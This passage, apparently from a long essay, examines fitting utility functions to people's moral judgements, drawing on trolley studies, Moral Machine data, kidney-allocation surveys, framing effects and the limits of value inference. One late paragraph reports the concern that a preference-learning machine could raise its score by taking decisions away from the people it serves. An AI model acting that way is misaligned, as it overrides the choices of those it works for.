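Suppose we want to predict Nadia's moral judgements in two cases. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. We begin with one point per life, so saving five by killing one scores 5 − 1 = 4, compared with 0 for doing nothing. The model predicts a 98% chance that Nadia will approve in each case.

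Like many people, Nadia approves of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the man, so we add a feature for pushing, with a penalty of 5. The push now scores 4 − 5 = −1, and the predicted chance that she approves of it falls to 27%. The prediction for diverting stays at 98%.

To test the new model, we ask Nadia about a push that would save eight people. The push scores 8 − 1 − 5 = 2, so the model predicts an 88% chance that she approves. One refusal means little, because under the model she refuses about one time in eight. But if the random amounts are independent, the chance that she refuses in three different cases with eight people is only about 1 in 600. If she does, the error is systematic, meaning that it recurs in one kind of case and is not just chance variation.

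We could raise the penalty to 10, which lowers the prediction for eight people to under 5%. The model then predicts that Nadia will almost certainly approve of a push that saves twenty. If she disapproves of that too, we can raise the penalty again, but any finite penalty implies that she would approve if the push saved enough people.

If Nadia refuses every push we ask about, her answers don't determine a best-fitting penalty. A penalty of 30 makes her refusals more probable than a penalty of 20 does, 40 makes them more probable still, and the fit keeps improving however large the penalty gets. Statisticians get a finite estimate by favouring small weights or by also using other people's answers, but a finite estimate doesn't show that Nadia would ever accept a trade-off.

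### Forty million answers

The largest collection of such judgements comes from the Moral Machine, a website that shows a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks visitors to choose between two outcomes, each of which kills someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. The scenes varied nine factors, including the number of characters, their ages and whether they were crossing the road legally. Each session had thirteen scenes, two for each of six factors and one at random, and the other three factors varied across all of them.

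The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's. This is an average over respondents and scenes, and it would be about the same whether everyone spared the young about three times in four or three quarters of people always spared the young and the rest always spared the old. About 490,000 respondents also answered questions about themselves, and dividing them by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences. Individuals within each group could still disagree, so the averages are not any one person's utility function.

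Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that the trolley-type format makes people appear to want to treat some lives as worth more than others. The format does seem to matter, because if the only options are killing a man and killing a woman, someone who thinks their sex is irrelevant can't say so, and whatever she chooses goes into the data as a preference.

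Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used the website's data to estimate weights for individuals in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018). They described the characters by 18 features, such as old, female and non-human, and combined a weighted sum of these features with the logit formula. A session gives only thirteen answers, which is too few to estimate 18 weights reliably, so they assumed that each person's weights vary around the average for her group. If Nadia never sees a scene with a doctor, the model estimates her weight for doctors from other people's answers and from how that weight correlates with the weights her own answers reveal.

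They drew samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 respondents, fitted the model to eight of each person's answers, and used it to predict the other five. Predictions improved as the samples grew, but those of a model that treated each person in isolation did not. In a separate sample of 1,727 Americans, people took longer to judge scenes where the model put the chance of either answer near 50%. This suggests that the model's uncertainty reflected real difficulty and not only careless answers.

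Using the group's answers to help estimate one person's utility function works less well for people with unusual views. If Nadia accepts an absolute rule that hardly anyone else accepts, the model may estimate from her eight answers that she is only slightly stricter than average. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) compared this kind of model with neural networks, which can learn complicated patterns without a formula chosen in advance. The networks did better when the group-based model's assumptions didn't match the population. But the participants were simulated, so the comparison didn't measure how often real people violate those assumptions.

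### What a more flexible model finds

Researchers can also use a neural network to find where a simpler model goes wrong. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, did this with about 15 million Moral Machine decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. (This Peterson is the computer scientist Joshua Peterson, not the philosopher who wrote *The Asymmetry Argument*.) They fitted each model to about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest.

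| Model | Accuracy on new dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| A weight for each of 20 kinds of character | 71.9% |
| Both of these | 75.6% |
| Both, plus six rules for particular kinds of comparison | 76.0% |
| Final model, with further rules and combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

These figures are closer to the maximum than they look. Each model makes the same prediction for everyone who sees a dilemma, so if people split 70 to 30, it can't be right more than 70% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues got an accuracy of 80.4% by predicting the most common answer to each dilemma, but this slightly overstates the maximum because they used the same answers to find the most common one and to measure accuracy.

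In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier analysis by the same researchers, a model that gave every character the same weight was right only 57.1% of the time. This doesn't mean people ignore numbers, because counting lives could not help much when at least ten of the thirteen scenes in a session have equal numbers on both sides.

In the table, the simple model scores nearly as well as the network, but it made large errors in certain cases. In one dilemma from the earlier analysis, a car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and swerving would kill a cat that is crossing legally. About 78% of people chose to save the woman. The simple model predicted 41% and the network 80%. The simple model had added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for crossing illegally, and the total outweighed the difference in value between the woman and the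 cat. Agrawal and colleagues corrected this by adding a rule that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals.

That rule failed for criminals, so they added another rule to weaken it. In a new experiment, they asked people to choose whether to save a human or a dog. When the car was heading for a human who was crossing legally, 88% saved a homeless man but 65% saved a criminal. Criminals fared worse than the other humans in all eighteen comparisons.

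Another error involved children. When a car was heading for a girl crossing illegally and the alternative was to kill an old woman, 66% of Moral Machine respondents saved the girl. When an adult woman was added to each side, only 53% saved the girl's side. If the girl was crossing legally, the figures were 89% and 87%. A sum of separate weights can't produce this change, because adding the same woman to both sides leaves the difference between them the same. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child who breaks the rules but not an adult who is with her. In a new experiment, they found significant differences in three of the four comparisons where they expected them. However, the percentages in their table differ in the opposite direction from the one they describe, perhaps because the column headings are swapped.

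A gap between a simple and a flexible model can therefore have several causes. The simple model may lack a feature, as ours did before we added the penalty for pushing. It will then err in the same direction wherever that feature occurs. It may also have the right features but miss an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another, as with the children. Or people may follow a rule that applies only in some comparisons, such as those between humans and animals.

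The last possibility is the most serious for a utility function, because the value of saving someone may then depend on who is on the other side. But we can sometimes rewrite such a rule as a fixed bonus. For example, a bonus for any outcome in which at least one human survives favours humans over animals and cancels out when there are humans on both sides.

### Eight patients and 28 pairs

A smaller survey shows how we could tell these causes apart. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. The eight patients differed in traits such as how much they drank and whether they had skin cancer, and each participant judged all 28 pairs. The researchers gave each patient a score p and assumed that people choose patient i over patient j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ).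 This is the logit formula again, with p equal to e^v.

Suppose three yes-or-no features generate the eight patients. A model with one weight for each feature has three parameters, and in it drinking counts equally against patients with and without cancer. A model with a separate score for each patient has seven parameters, because only the ratios of the eight scores matter. If the second model predicts new answers better than the first, the features interact. If the second model still makes systematic errors about some of the 28 pairs, no set of fixed patient scores can account for the answers under this model. This could happen if, for example, people consider drinking only when neither patient has cancer.

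However, this test can mislead when the answers come from different people. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) objects that a single set of scores assumes society's preferences are fairly uniform, whereas the participants' preferences varied greatly.

Suppose half the people in a traffic survey care only about saving the younger pedestrian, and the other half care only about saving whoever is crossing legally. People who see no relevant difference between the two pedestrians toss a coin.

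| Status of the younger pedestrian | Share who save the younger | Prediction from two added weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same legal status as the older | 75% | 75% |
| Crossing illegally, older legally | 50% | 50% |
| Crossing legally, older illegally | 100% | 90% |

The first two rows fix the weights for age and legal status at about 1.1 each, so the young pedestrian in the third row leads by 2.2 points and the formula gives 90%. A flexible model would fit an interaction between age and legal status, even though nobody in the survey combines the two. Some of the rules that Agrawal and colleagues found in their pooled data may likewise reflect differences between people rather than a complicated rule that anyone follows.

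### Penalties for forbidden exchanges

A researcher can also build a special rule into the model from the start. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, extended the logit model with a term that penalizes trade-offs people may find improper because they set one sphere of life against another, such as friendship against the market. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, applied a model of this kind to decisions about health, where exchanging lives for money may be taboo.

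Suppose each additional road death counts −1 and each €100 a household saves in tax counts 0.2. A scheme that saves each household €600 but causes one additional death scores 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so the model predicts 55% support. A penalty of 2 for trading lives against money lowers the score to −1.8 and the predicted support to 14%. A scheme that saves both lives and money involves no such trade, so it receives no penalty.

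Tripling the weight of a death to −3 would also give the scheme a score of −1.8. To tell the two explanations apart, we can ask, for example, about a scheme with twice the tax saving and two additional deaths. With the taboo penalty, this scores 2.4 − 2 − 2 = −1.6, and the model predicts 17% support. With the heavier weight, it scores 2.4 − 6 = −3.6, and the model predicts 3%. If we kept the original tax saving, the scores would be −2.8 and −4.8 and the predictions 6% and below 1%, and it would take a lot of answers to detect so small a difference.

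### Better fit, worse prediction

Adding a term to a model never makes its best fit to the existing answers worse, because the computer can always set the new term's weight to zero. Some other weight usually fits slightly better, even if the term represents an irrelevant feature.

Suppose Omar approves of a certain kind of push three times out of four, whatever the colour of the victim's coat. We ask him about eight cases, four with a red coat and four with a blue one. By chance, he approves all four pushes with a red coat and two of the four with a blue one. A model that ignores coats estimates a 75% chance of approval in every case. A model that includes them estimates 100% for red and 50% for blue, which makes the eight answers more than five times as probable. But the true chance is 75% for both colours, so the model that includes coats predicts new answers less accurately. If we score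 an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, its average squared error on new answers is 0.25, compared with 0.19 for the model that ignores coats.

With enough answers, such accidents even out, so flexible models need large samples. Agrawal and colleagues' neural network had more than 3,000 adjustable numbers, and in their earlier analysis it outperformed the simple models only with more than about 100,000 decisions. No one person will answer that many questions about trolleys, so a simple function with known faults may predict her judgements better than a network that could in principle learn all her rules.

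Adding terms doesn't necessarily make a model much more accurate, even with millions of answers. Agrawal and colleagues added every combination of two or three features to their simple model, giving it 1,562 terms, but its accuracy on new dilemmas rose only from 75.6% to 75.7%. They studied the model's errors and found that it needed a rule for humans against animals and another for old against young. The website's designers had built both comparisons into the scenes, along with four others, and adding a rule for each of the six raised the accuracy to 76.0%. Whether a scene sets humans against animals depends on all the characters at once, so no combination of two or three features can fully express it.

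Studying errors has its own danger, because the largest ones may be faults in the data. Let f be the true share of people who would choose an option, g the simple model's prediction and y the share observed. If y differs from f by random noise with variance σ², the expected squared error is

E(y − g)² = E(f − g)² + σ²

We can learn about the model only from the first term on the right. The simple model was furthest from the data in a dilemma where a car was heading for four people and could swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, over 99% of 649 respondents let the people die, but only 11% to 26% did so in 44 similar dilemmas. Adding a rule to explain the odd result would have made the model worse.

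Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for the cases where the simple model's predictions differed most from the neural network's, rather than from the data. The network predicted that 17% would let the four people die, close to the simple model's 12%, so the researchers had no reason to add a rule. The method works if the network's errors are small enough compared with the noise. A person still has to identify what the discrepancies have in common. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) proposes a way to automate parts of this work, but demonstrates it on choices with several attributes, not on moral choices.

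Added rules also change the meaning of the other weights. In the final model, a man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, because a separate rule for humans against animals, with a weight of 1.034, accounts for most of the difference between them. The model with combinations of two and three features, with the unhelpful ones removed, gives a man 0.692 and a dog 0.152, and is only one percentage point less accurate. We therefore can't infer how much people value dogs from either model's weight for a dog alone.

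Testing a model on new dilemmas protects against accidents like Omar's coats, but only for similar kinds of dilemmas. The website's scenes had at most five characters on each side, and every outcome meant certain death for one group. A model could predict a person's judgements in all of them and still be wrong about whether that person would kill one person to save a thousand, or accept a small risk of killing someone.

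To estimate attitudes to risk, we have to ask about risky choices. Peterson et al. (2021) did this for ordinary gambles. They kept the expected utility rule and the logit formula but used a neural network to learn the utility function without assuming its shape. The same method could in principle be used on risky rescues. If the model still made systematic errors with enough data, the shape of the utility function would not explain them, and we would have to look at how the model describes outcomes, combines them with probabilities or turns values into choices.

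## When a person's judgements contradict the fitted function

Adding features or learning a more flexible utility function can help only if a person's answers are consistent. If Nadia approves of a rescue plan on Monday and rejects it on Tuesday because somebody has reworded it, no function that depends only on what the plan does can match both answers. Psychologists have found such conflicts when they change the wording of a moral question, the order of the questions or the way they display the options, and sometimes when they just repeat the question.

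### The same outcomes in different words

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read about the lives each programme would save, and another group of 155 read about the deaths under each programme.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose certainty | Chose the gamble |
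|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do | 22% | 78% |

Saving 200 of the 600 people means 400 die, so the two certain options are identical, and so are the two gambles. The answers violate what Kahneman and Tversky (1984) call invariance, the requirement that preferences should not depend on how the options are described. Tversky and Kahneman observed the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

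Nobody answered both versions, so the experiment didn't show that any particular person contradicted themselves. But 72% of people preferred certainty with one wording, and only 22% did with the other. If the two groups were alike, at least half of these people would have answered differently if they had read the other version.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this by proposing that people value gains and losses from a starting point, not final outcomes. The first wording starts from everyone's death and the second from everyone's survival. Each further life gained or lost counts for less than the one before. Suppose that gaining n lives is worth √n and losing n lives is worth −√n.

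- When the wording mentions lives saved, the certain option is worth √200, or about 14.1, and the gamble 1/3 × √600, or about 8.2.
- When the wording mentions deaths, the certain option is worth −√400 = −20, and the gamble 2/3 × −√600, or about −16.3.

One formula therefore gives both majority answers. Their full theory also makes losses count for more than gains and adjusts the probabilities. But the formula needs a starting point, and here only the wording supplies one. We could recover a utility function by including the wording in the outcome, as in "200 people alive, described as saved". Broome's limit on splitting outcomes allows this only if the wording gives people a reason to prefer one result to the other, and hardly anyone thinks it does.

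A reader might also take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and suppose that some of the others will survive. The two wordings would then describe different outcomes to her, so her answers would not conflict. We could check by asking what she expects to happen to the other 400.

Describing the chances differently can have a similar effect. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents thought a sure loss of 75 lives was worse than an 80% chance of losing 100, but preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 to an 8% chance of losing 100. This violates the independence axiom, much as Allais's lotteries do, because the second choice is the same as the first with both probabilities divided by ten. Tversky and Kahneman then described the second choice in two stages. There was a 10% chance that a dangerous virus carried the disease, and if it did, one programme would lose 75 lives for certain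 and the other would have an 80% chance of losing 100. The overall probabilities were still 10% and 8%, but people now answered as they had in the first choice.

### The order of the questions

Philosophers' moral judgements also depend on the order in which they read cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. One pair described diverting a trolley and pushing someone in front of it. People who read about the push first were more likely to judge the two acts alike, and the order affected judgements of the diversion more than judgements of the push. The effects were about the same size in all the groups. A utility function can't reproduce them because it gives diverting the trolley the same value regardless of which case the reader saw first.

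The order of the cases also influenced which general principles the philosophers went on to accept. People who have just judged the diversion and the push alike have less reason to accept the doctrine of double effect, which would distinguish the two cases. Order affected philosophers' support for the doctrine and for a principle about luck and blame, but not for a principle that distinguishes acts from omissions. Among non-philosophers, order affected support only for the principle about acts and omissions.

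In a follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with other graduate degrees. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made that half wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Participants also chose between programmes like Tversky and Kahneman's, with outcomes described as lives saved in one scenario and as deaths in another.

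The philosophers showed substantial effects of both wording and order, no smaller than those of the other academics. The effects were also no smaller among people who had to wait fifteen seconds, or who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on these issues. Fifteen seconds is little time to reflect, and a long discussion might do more, but familiarity with the problem doesn't remove the effects. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed the order effects.

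### Values that people say they will not trade

Some people refuse in advance to make the trade-offs that a utility function is meant to measure. Baron and Spranca called such commitments protected values in 1997. Researchers identify them by asking, for example, whether causing the extinction of fish species is unobjectionable, acceptable for great enough benefits, or "not acceptable no matter how great the benefits".

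*Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) describes Ritov and Baron's 1999 study of protected values. In one case, opening a dam would save 20 species of fish upstream but kill two species downstream. People with a protected value for fish species were less likely to open the dam, and some would not kill even one species to save 20.

These refusals to kill one species to save others conflict with any function that gives killing a species a finite penalty and lets enough saved species outweigh it. The refusals are consistent with each other, because a ranking with an absolute prohibition can represent them. People contradict themselves only if they also accept the trade in another setting, and Bartels found some evidence that they do.

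He asked 48 students to rate officials' decisions in seven problems, from 1 (strong disapproval) to 8 (strong approval). In one problem, a disease will kill 600 children unless an official orders a vaccination that will kill 480. In every problem, acting destroys 80% of what is at stake, while doing nothing loses all of it. The students first rated each decision separately.

| Decision | Average rating with a protected value | Average rating without one |
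|---|---|---|
| Act and cause 80% of the loss | 4.30 | 5.39 |
| Do nothing and lose everything | 4.07 | 4.17 |

A protected value lowered approval of acting by about one point and hardly affected approval of doing nothing. About two months later, 32 of the students returned and rated both decisions side by side. They strongly preferred acting in all seven problems, and a protected value no longer reliably reduced that preference. So the rule against doing harm had less influence when students saw both decisions together, although the separate versions had already described what would happen if the official did nothing.

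All the students who returned saw the decisions together, so the two months that had passed or their earlier practice may explain part of the change. The students were also judging officials' decisions, and a person can approve of a decision she would refuse to make herself.

In another of his experiments, Bartels gave 71 students 14 dilemmas about harming one person to save others. On a scale from 0 for refusing to 1 for agreeing, their answers to the standard versions, which put a group of six at risk, averaged 0.45. The average rose to 0.54 when the group was twenty. A function that counts lives can explain that difference. But when Bartels kept the standard numbers and added a vivid sentence about the harm, the average fell to 0.37. In one dilemma, soldiers will find and kill everyone in a cellar unless someone smothers a crying baby, and the added sentence describes the baby struggling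 to breathe. The sentence doesn't change who lives or dies, though it may remind readers of suffering they had overlooked.

Bartels also discusses a 2006 study in which Nichols and Mallon asked participants about pushing a man to his death to stop a virus from killing billions of people. Of the participants, 68% said the push broke a moral rule, but only 24% thought it was wrong all things considered. Similarly, a person who calls killing fish unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits" may be stating her commitment to a rule, without having thought about what she would say in an extreme case.

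### Ten sessions of kidney patients

People can also change their answers when the content of the question stays the same. In the larger of the two experiments in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each session included 60 comparisons, and six pairs appeared twice, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The researchers analysed the answers of the 52 people who completed at least half of the comparisons.

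In one of these pairs, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years for a kidney. The second would gain twenty years, had no dependants and had waited three years. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Participants chose the first patient in 53% of all answers. But on average, each participant made their own more common choice about 86% of the time, so the near-even split came more from disagreement between people than from individuals changing their minds.

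The figures were similar for two other controversial pairs, and at least 99% for three easy ones. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs. The researchers also cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8–20% of participants changed their judgement about sacrificing some people to save others.

The measure of stability slightly overstates how stable people's answers are when they have no preference. Someone who tossed a coin for each of twenty answers would choose one patient more often than the other by luck, and would score about 59% on average instead of 50%.

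Careless clicking probably doesn't explain many of the changes. The website asked participants to confirm each choice, and for the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer, on average, when they gave the answer they chose less often for a controversial pair. Participants generally changed their answers more often when their estimated weights gave the two patients similar totals, as a random utility model predicts.

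The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. For one type of model, the predictions from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while those from sessions with two different people agreed on about 73%. For a simulated participant who always applied the same strict rule, agreement was about 89%. The researchers take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But agreement would also be lower for someone with a fixed utility function and some random variation in their choices, because the simulated participant made no random errors. A fairer comparison would simulate people with fixed weights and as much random variation as the real participants showed.

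### Noise, bias, an omitted value or no settled view

A conflict between two answers can have several causes, and how we should change the model depends on which one is at work.

| Cause | What we would expect | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation | Answers change in both directions, mostly when the options are close | Repeat the same question on different days |
| A bias the person would disown | Answers shift the same way whenever the wording or order changes | Show both versions together |
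| A moral feature missing from the model | Answers shift the same way, and she defends the difference | Ask for her reason, then vary that feature in a new case |
| No settled view | Her answer still depends on how we ask, even after she has compared the versions | Repeat the comparison in a different order |

Suppose Nadia answers the disease problem twelve times over several months, six times in each wording. She chooses the certain programme every time the question mentions lives saved and never when it mentions deaths. If she had chosen by coin toss, the chance of this pattern would be 1 in 4,096, so we can rule out chance variation as the only explanation.

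Repeating a question can also reveal a change of mind. Someone who chooses one kidney patient five times and then the other patient five times has the same stability score as someone who switches back and forth at random. But in ten coin tosses, the chance of at most one switch between heads and tails is only about 2%. A single switch therefore suggests that she changed her mind, and we might fit one function to her earlier answers and another to her later ones.

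Showing both versions together works best when the person can easily see the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices about money. In the first, most chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, most chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. Of the original respondents, 73% chose the worse combination and 3% chose the better one. When 86 other people saw the combined options, all of them chose the better one.

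In moral cases, a person may have a reason for giving different answers. Nadia might say that "400 people will die if we adopt this programme" makes the programme sound responsible for the deaths, and that she objects to causing deaths more than to failing to prevent them. If so, the model omits something she cares about. To test this, we could describe two programmes in the same words, except that the medicine kills people in one and the disease kills them in the other. If her answers depend on which one kills them, we should add that distinction to the model.

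We need the further case because people sometimes give reasons that can't explain their answers. Bartels cites work by Cushman and colleagues, whose participants could reliably point to the difference between acts and omissions when it had affected their judgements, but sometimes appealed to principles that didn't fit their answers. Given Schwitzgebel and Cushman's finding about order, the principle someone offers in defence of an answer may also depend on which case she read first.

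A person may answer differently from one day to the next either because she has no settled view or because she thinks two options are equally good. Slightly improving one option can help distinguish these cases. If Nadia thinks two kidney patients have equal claims, an extra month of life for one of them should make her choose that patient consistently. If she still wavers, she may have no settled view about how years of life compare with time spent waiting, though random variation in her answers could also hide the effect of such a small improvement.

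### The same answers from different values

All these tests assume that we know which of a person's answers reflect her values. Nadia's penalty of five points for pushing someone could mean that she values not pushing people, as we assumed, or that she values only lives and an aversion to physical contact takes five points off the score before she answers. Both accounts predict the same answers in every case, because her answers depend only on the sum of her values and her bias.

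Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which states what she values, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions. The planner covers all her reasoning, including her mistakes. Her policy π is what she would do in every possible situation, so that

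p(R) = π

We can observe the policy π, but not the planner p or the reward function R. For any π and R, there is a planner for which p(R) = π, since one such planner ignores R and always produces π. Here are some descriptions of Nadia that all fit her answers.

| What Nadia values | How she turns her values into answers |
|---|---|
| Saving lives and not pushing people | She tends to choose the option she values more |
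| Saving lives only | She does the same, but an aversion to pushing biases her |
| Nothing | She gives these answers whatever she values |
| Deaths and pushing people | She tends to choose the option she values less |

The last description fits perfectly, though it sounds mad. It reverses both the sign of everything she values and the way she chooses, so the reversals cancel out.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to produce Nadia's behaviour. Once it does, it needs hardly any more code to specify that she values nothing, or to reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward function. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether she likes saving lives or hates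 it.

A realistic account of her values and mistakes would probably need a longer program, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. This claim is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, and the whole result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

We can still predict Nadia's answers despite this result, since every description in the table predicts the same ones. The result matters if we want to say which of her answers are mistakes. Collecting more answers won't settle that, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that we already know what she would do in every situation, including what she would say after seeing two wordings side by side and what reasons she would give.

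They illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice must call or fold, and she calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. She wants opposite things in the two cases, but her action is the same. In practice, we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but to infer what she wants from that, we would have to assume that she then acts on it.

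Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions we need "normative", because observation alone can't supply them. Several would help with Nadia:

- She usually chooses what she values more. This rules out the version of her who loves deaths and keeps choosing badly.
- Wording that doesn't change the outcomes doesn't change their value. This makes her reversal in the disease problem a mistake, but doesn't tell us which of her two answers is wrong.
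- Her answers count for more when she has compared both versions. This can tell us which answer to keep.
- If she gives a reason and applies it consistently to new cases, it reflects something she values. If she defends her objection to pushing in this way, the five points belong to her values and not to a bias.

These assumptions are reasonable, but they can conflict. A student in Bartels's study might approve of the deadly vaccination when she sees both decisions together, yet say that killing children is worse than letting them die. We will reduce the penalty for killing if we trust her comparison, but keep it if we trust her stated reason.

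### Correcting a person's answers

Some writers think a utility function should correct some of people's judgements. Tversky and Kahneman compare a change of wording to a change of viewpoint. If one mountain looks taller than another from the north but shorter from the south, at least one impression is wrong. They think preferences should likewise stay the same when only the description changes.

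Baron extends this criticism to moral rules. He considers it an error to oppose a vaccine trial because a few children would die of side effects, when the trial would save thousands. The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Bartels quotes, was prepared to bet that the more realistic the examples became, the more likely people would be to accept the utilitarian answer on reflection.

The opposing view is that a function used in this way no longer represents the person. As Bartels explains, philosophers who defend moral rules treat our outrage at certain sacrifices as evidence that a moral theory should accommodate. If someone refuses to kill one species to save twenty, and we give killing a finite penalty only because our model requires one, we are telling her what to think. We also make the model impossible to refute if we treat every disagreement with it as her mistake.

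This is a strong objection to correcting answers without any independent standard, but we can avoid it by saying in advance which answers the function should predict. Suppose Nadia chooses the certain programme when the question mentions lives saved and the gamble when it mentions deaths. When she sees both wordings together, she chooses the certain programme in each. A function that always favours certainty gets half of her original answers wrong, but it predicts that she will choose the certain programme when she compares both wordings of a new problem with different numbers. If she keeps choosing the gamble there, the function is wrong about her.

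Such corrections are easier to justify for wording than for moral rules. Most people can see that "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same result, and someone can reject the influence of wording and still be affected by it. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, participants who already knew about framing effects were as susceptible to them as the rest. By contrast, many people still believe that killing is worse than letting die after considering both.

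In side-by-side ratings, Bartels's students approved of acting even when it broke a rule they had called absolute. This may not support Hare, because putting 480 deaths next to 600 makes the numbers easy to compare, just as describing a struggling baby makes the harm hard to ignore, and it isn't obvious that either presentation shows what people really think. Arguments can also change people's judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's lotteries, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A person's considered judgement may therefore depend on which arguments she happens to hear.

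Whether the function is meant to predict a person's judgements or correct them matters more if somebody intends to act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss machines that learn what people want from their behaviour. If such a machine treats every departure from the function as a mistake, it can score better by taking decisions away from the person. That may be harmless if the machine only ignores the effect of a question's wording, but not if it has mistaken one of the person's values for a bias.

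When a person's answers remain unsettled after she has compared the versions, we can keep more than one function for her. In the kidney study, for example, we could keep the functions from all ten of a person's sessions. If they all rank the same patient higher, we can attribute that preference to her. If they differ, we can leave the two patients unranked, much as we did with the range of penalties for a broken promise. This approach makes fewer predictions than a single function does, but it doesn't attribute to her a preference she expressed in only some of the sessions.

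## What a matching utility function explains

Nadia would give the same answers whether her penalty for pushing someone was one of her values or a bias. Moral theories raise a similar problem. Suppose a utility function matches every verdict of a theory that forbids breaking promises. Someone who believes the theory may think breaking a promise is wrong because it betrays the person who relied on it. The function only assigns a lower number to outcomes in which someone breaks a promise.

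What the match shows depends on why we wanted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three purposes for which philosophers consequentialize a theory.

| Purpose | What they conclude if it works | How closely the verdicts must match |
|---|---|---|
| To find a better theory | We should accept the new theory and reject the old one | Closely, but it may be worth giving up some verdicts |
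| To show that the two theories differ only in notation | There was nothing to disagree about | Exactly |
| To gain a practical tool, for example for risky choices | Nothing about which theory is true | Exactly |

Schroeder points out in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that nobody can achieve both of the first two aims, because if the theories differ only in notation, neither can be better than the other.

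### Restating theories in the other direction

In his asymmetry argument, Peterson counts the match in favour of consequentialism, which he thinks can absorb theories of rights and duties but can't be absorbed by them. In a 2010 passage that Schroeder quotes, Peterson adds that duty ethics is no further from utilitarianism than one kind of utilitarianism is from another.

However, we can also restate theories in the opposite direction. On one interpretation of Kant, an act is right because it shows proper respect for humanity. If we assume that an act shows proper respect exactly when it produces the most happiness, we get a Kantian theory with all the verdicts of utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general method. Suppose that according to one theory, acts are right because they are F, and according to another, because they are G. If the same acts could be both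 F and G, we can assume that they are, and keep F as the explanation. William Paley held a theory of this form, on which we should maximize happiness because God wills it.

Rules can also depend on consequences. According to Schroeder, if we may kill one person only to save at least fifty, Frances Kamm would interpret this threshold as an absolute prohibition on killing to save fewer than fifty. Similarly, the captain with a threshold of 1,000 lives could follow the rule "never kill to save fewer than 1,000 people". Nothing outweighs this rule, but the number of lives at stake determines whether it applies.

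Peterson might object that "respect" doesn't ordinarily mean producing the most happiness. But we don't ordinarily call an outcome better just because somebody else did the killing, either. If consequentialists may stretch "good outcome" to include promises, motives and the killer's identity, Kantians may stretch "respect" too. If both terms must keep their ordinary meanings, consequentialism can't absorb its rivals. Either way, there is no asymmetry, so a preference for consequentialism needs some other support.

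### What makes consequentialism attractive

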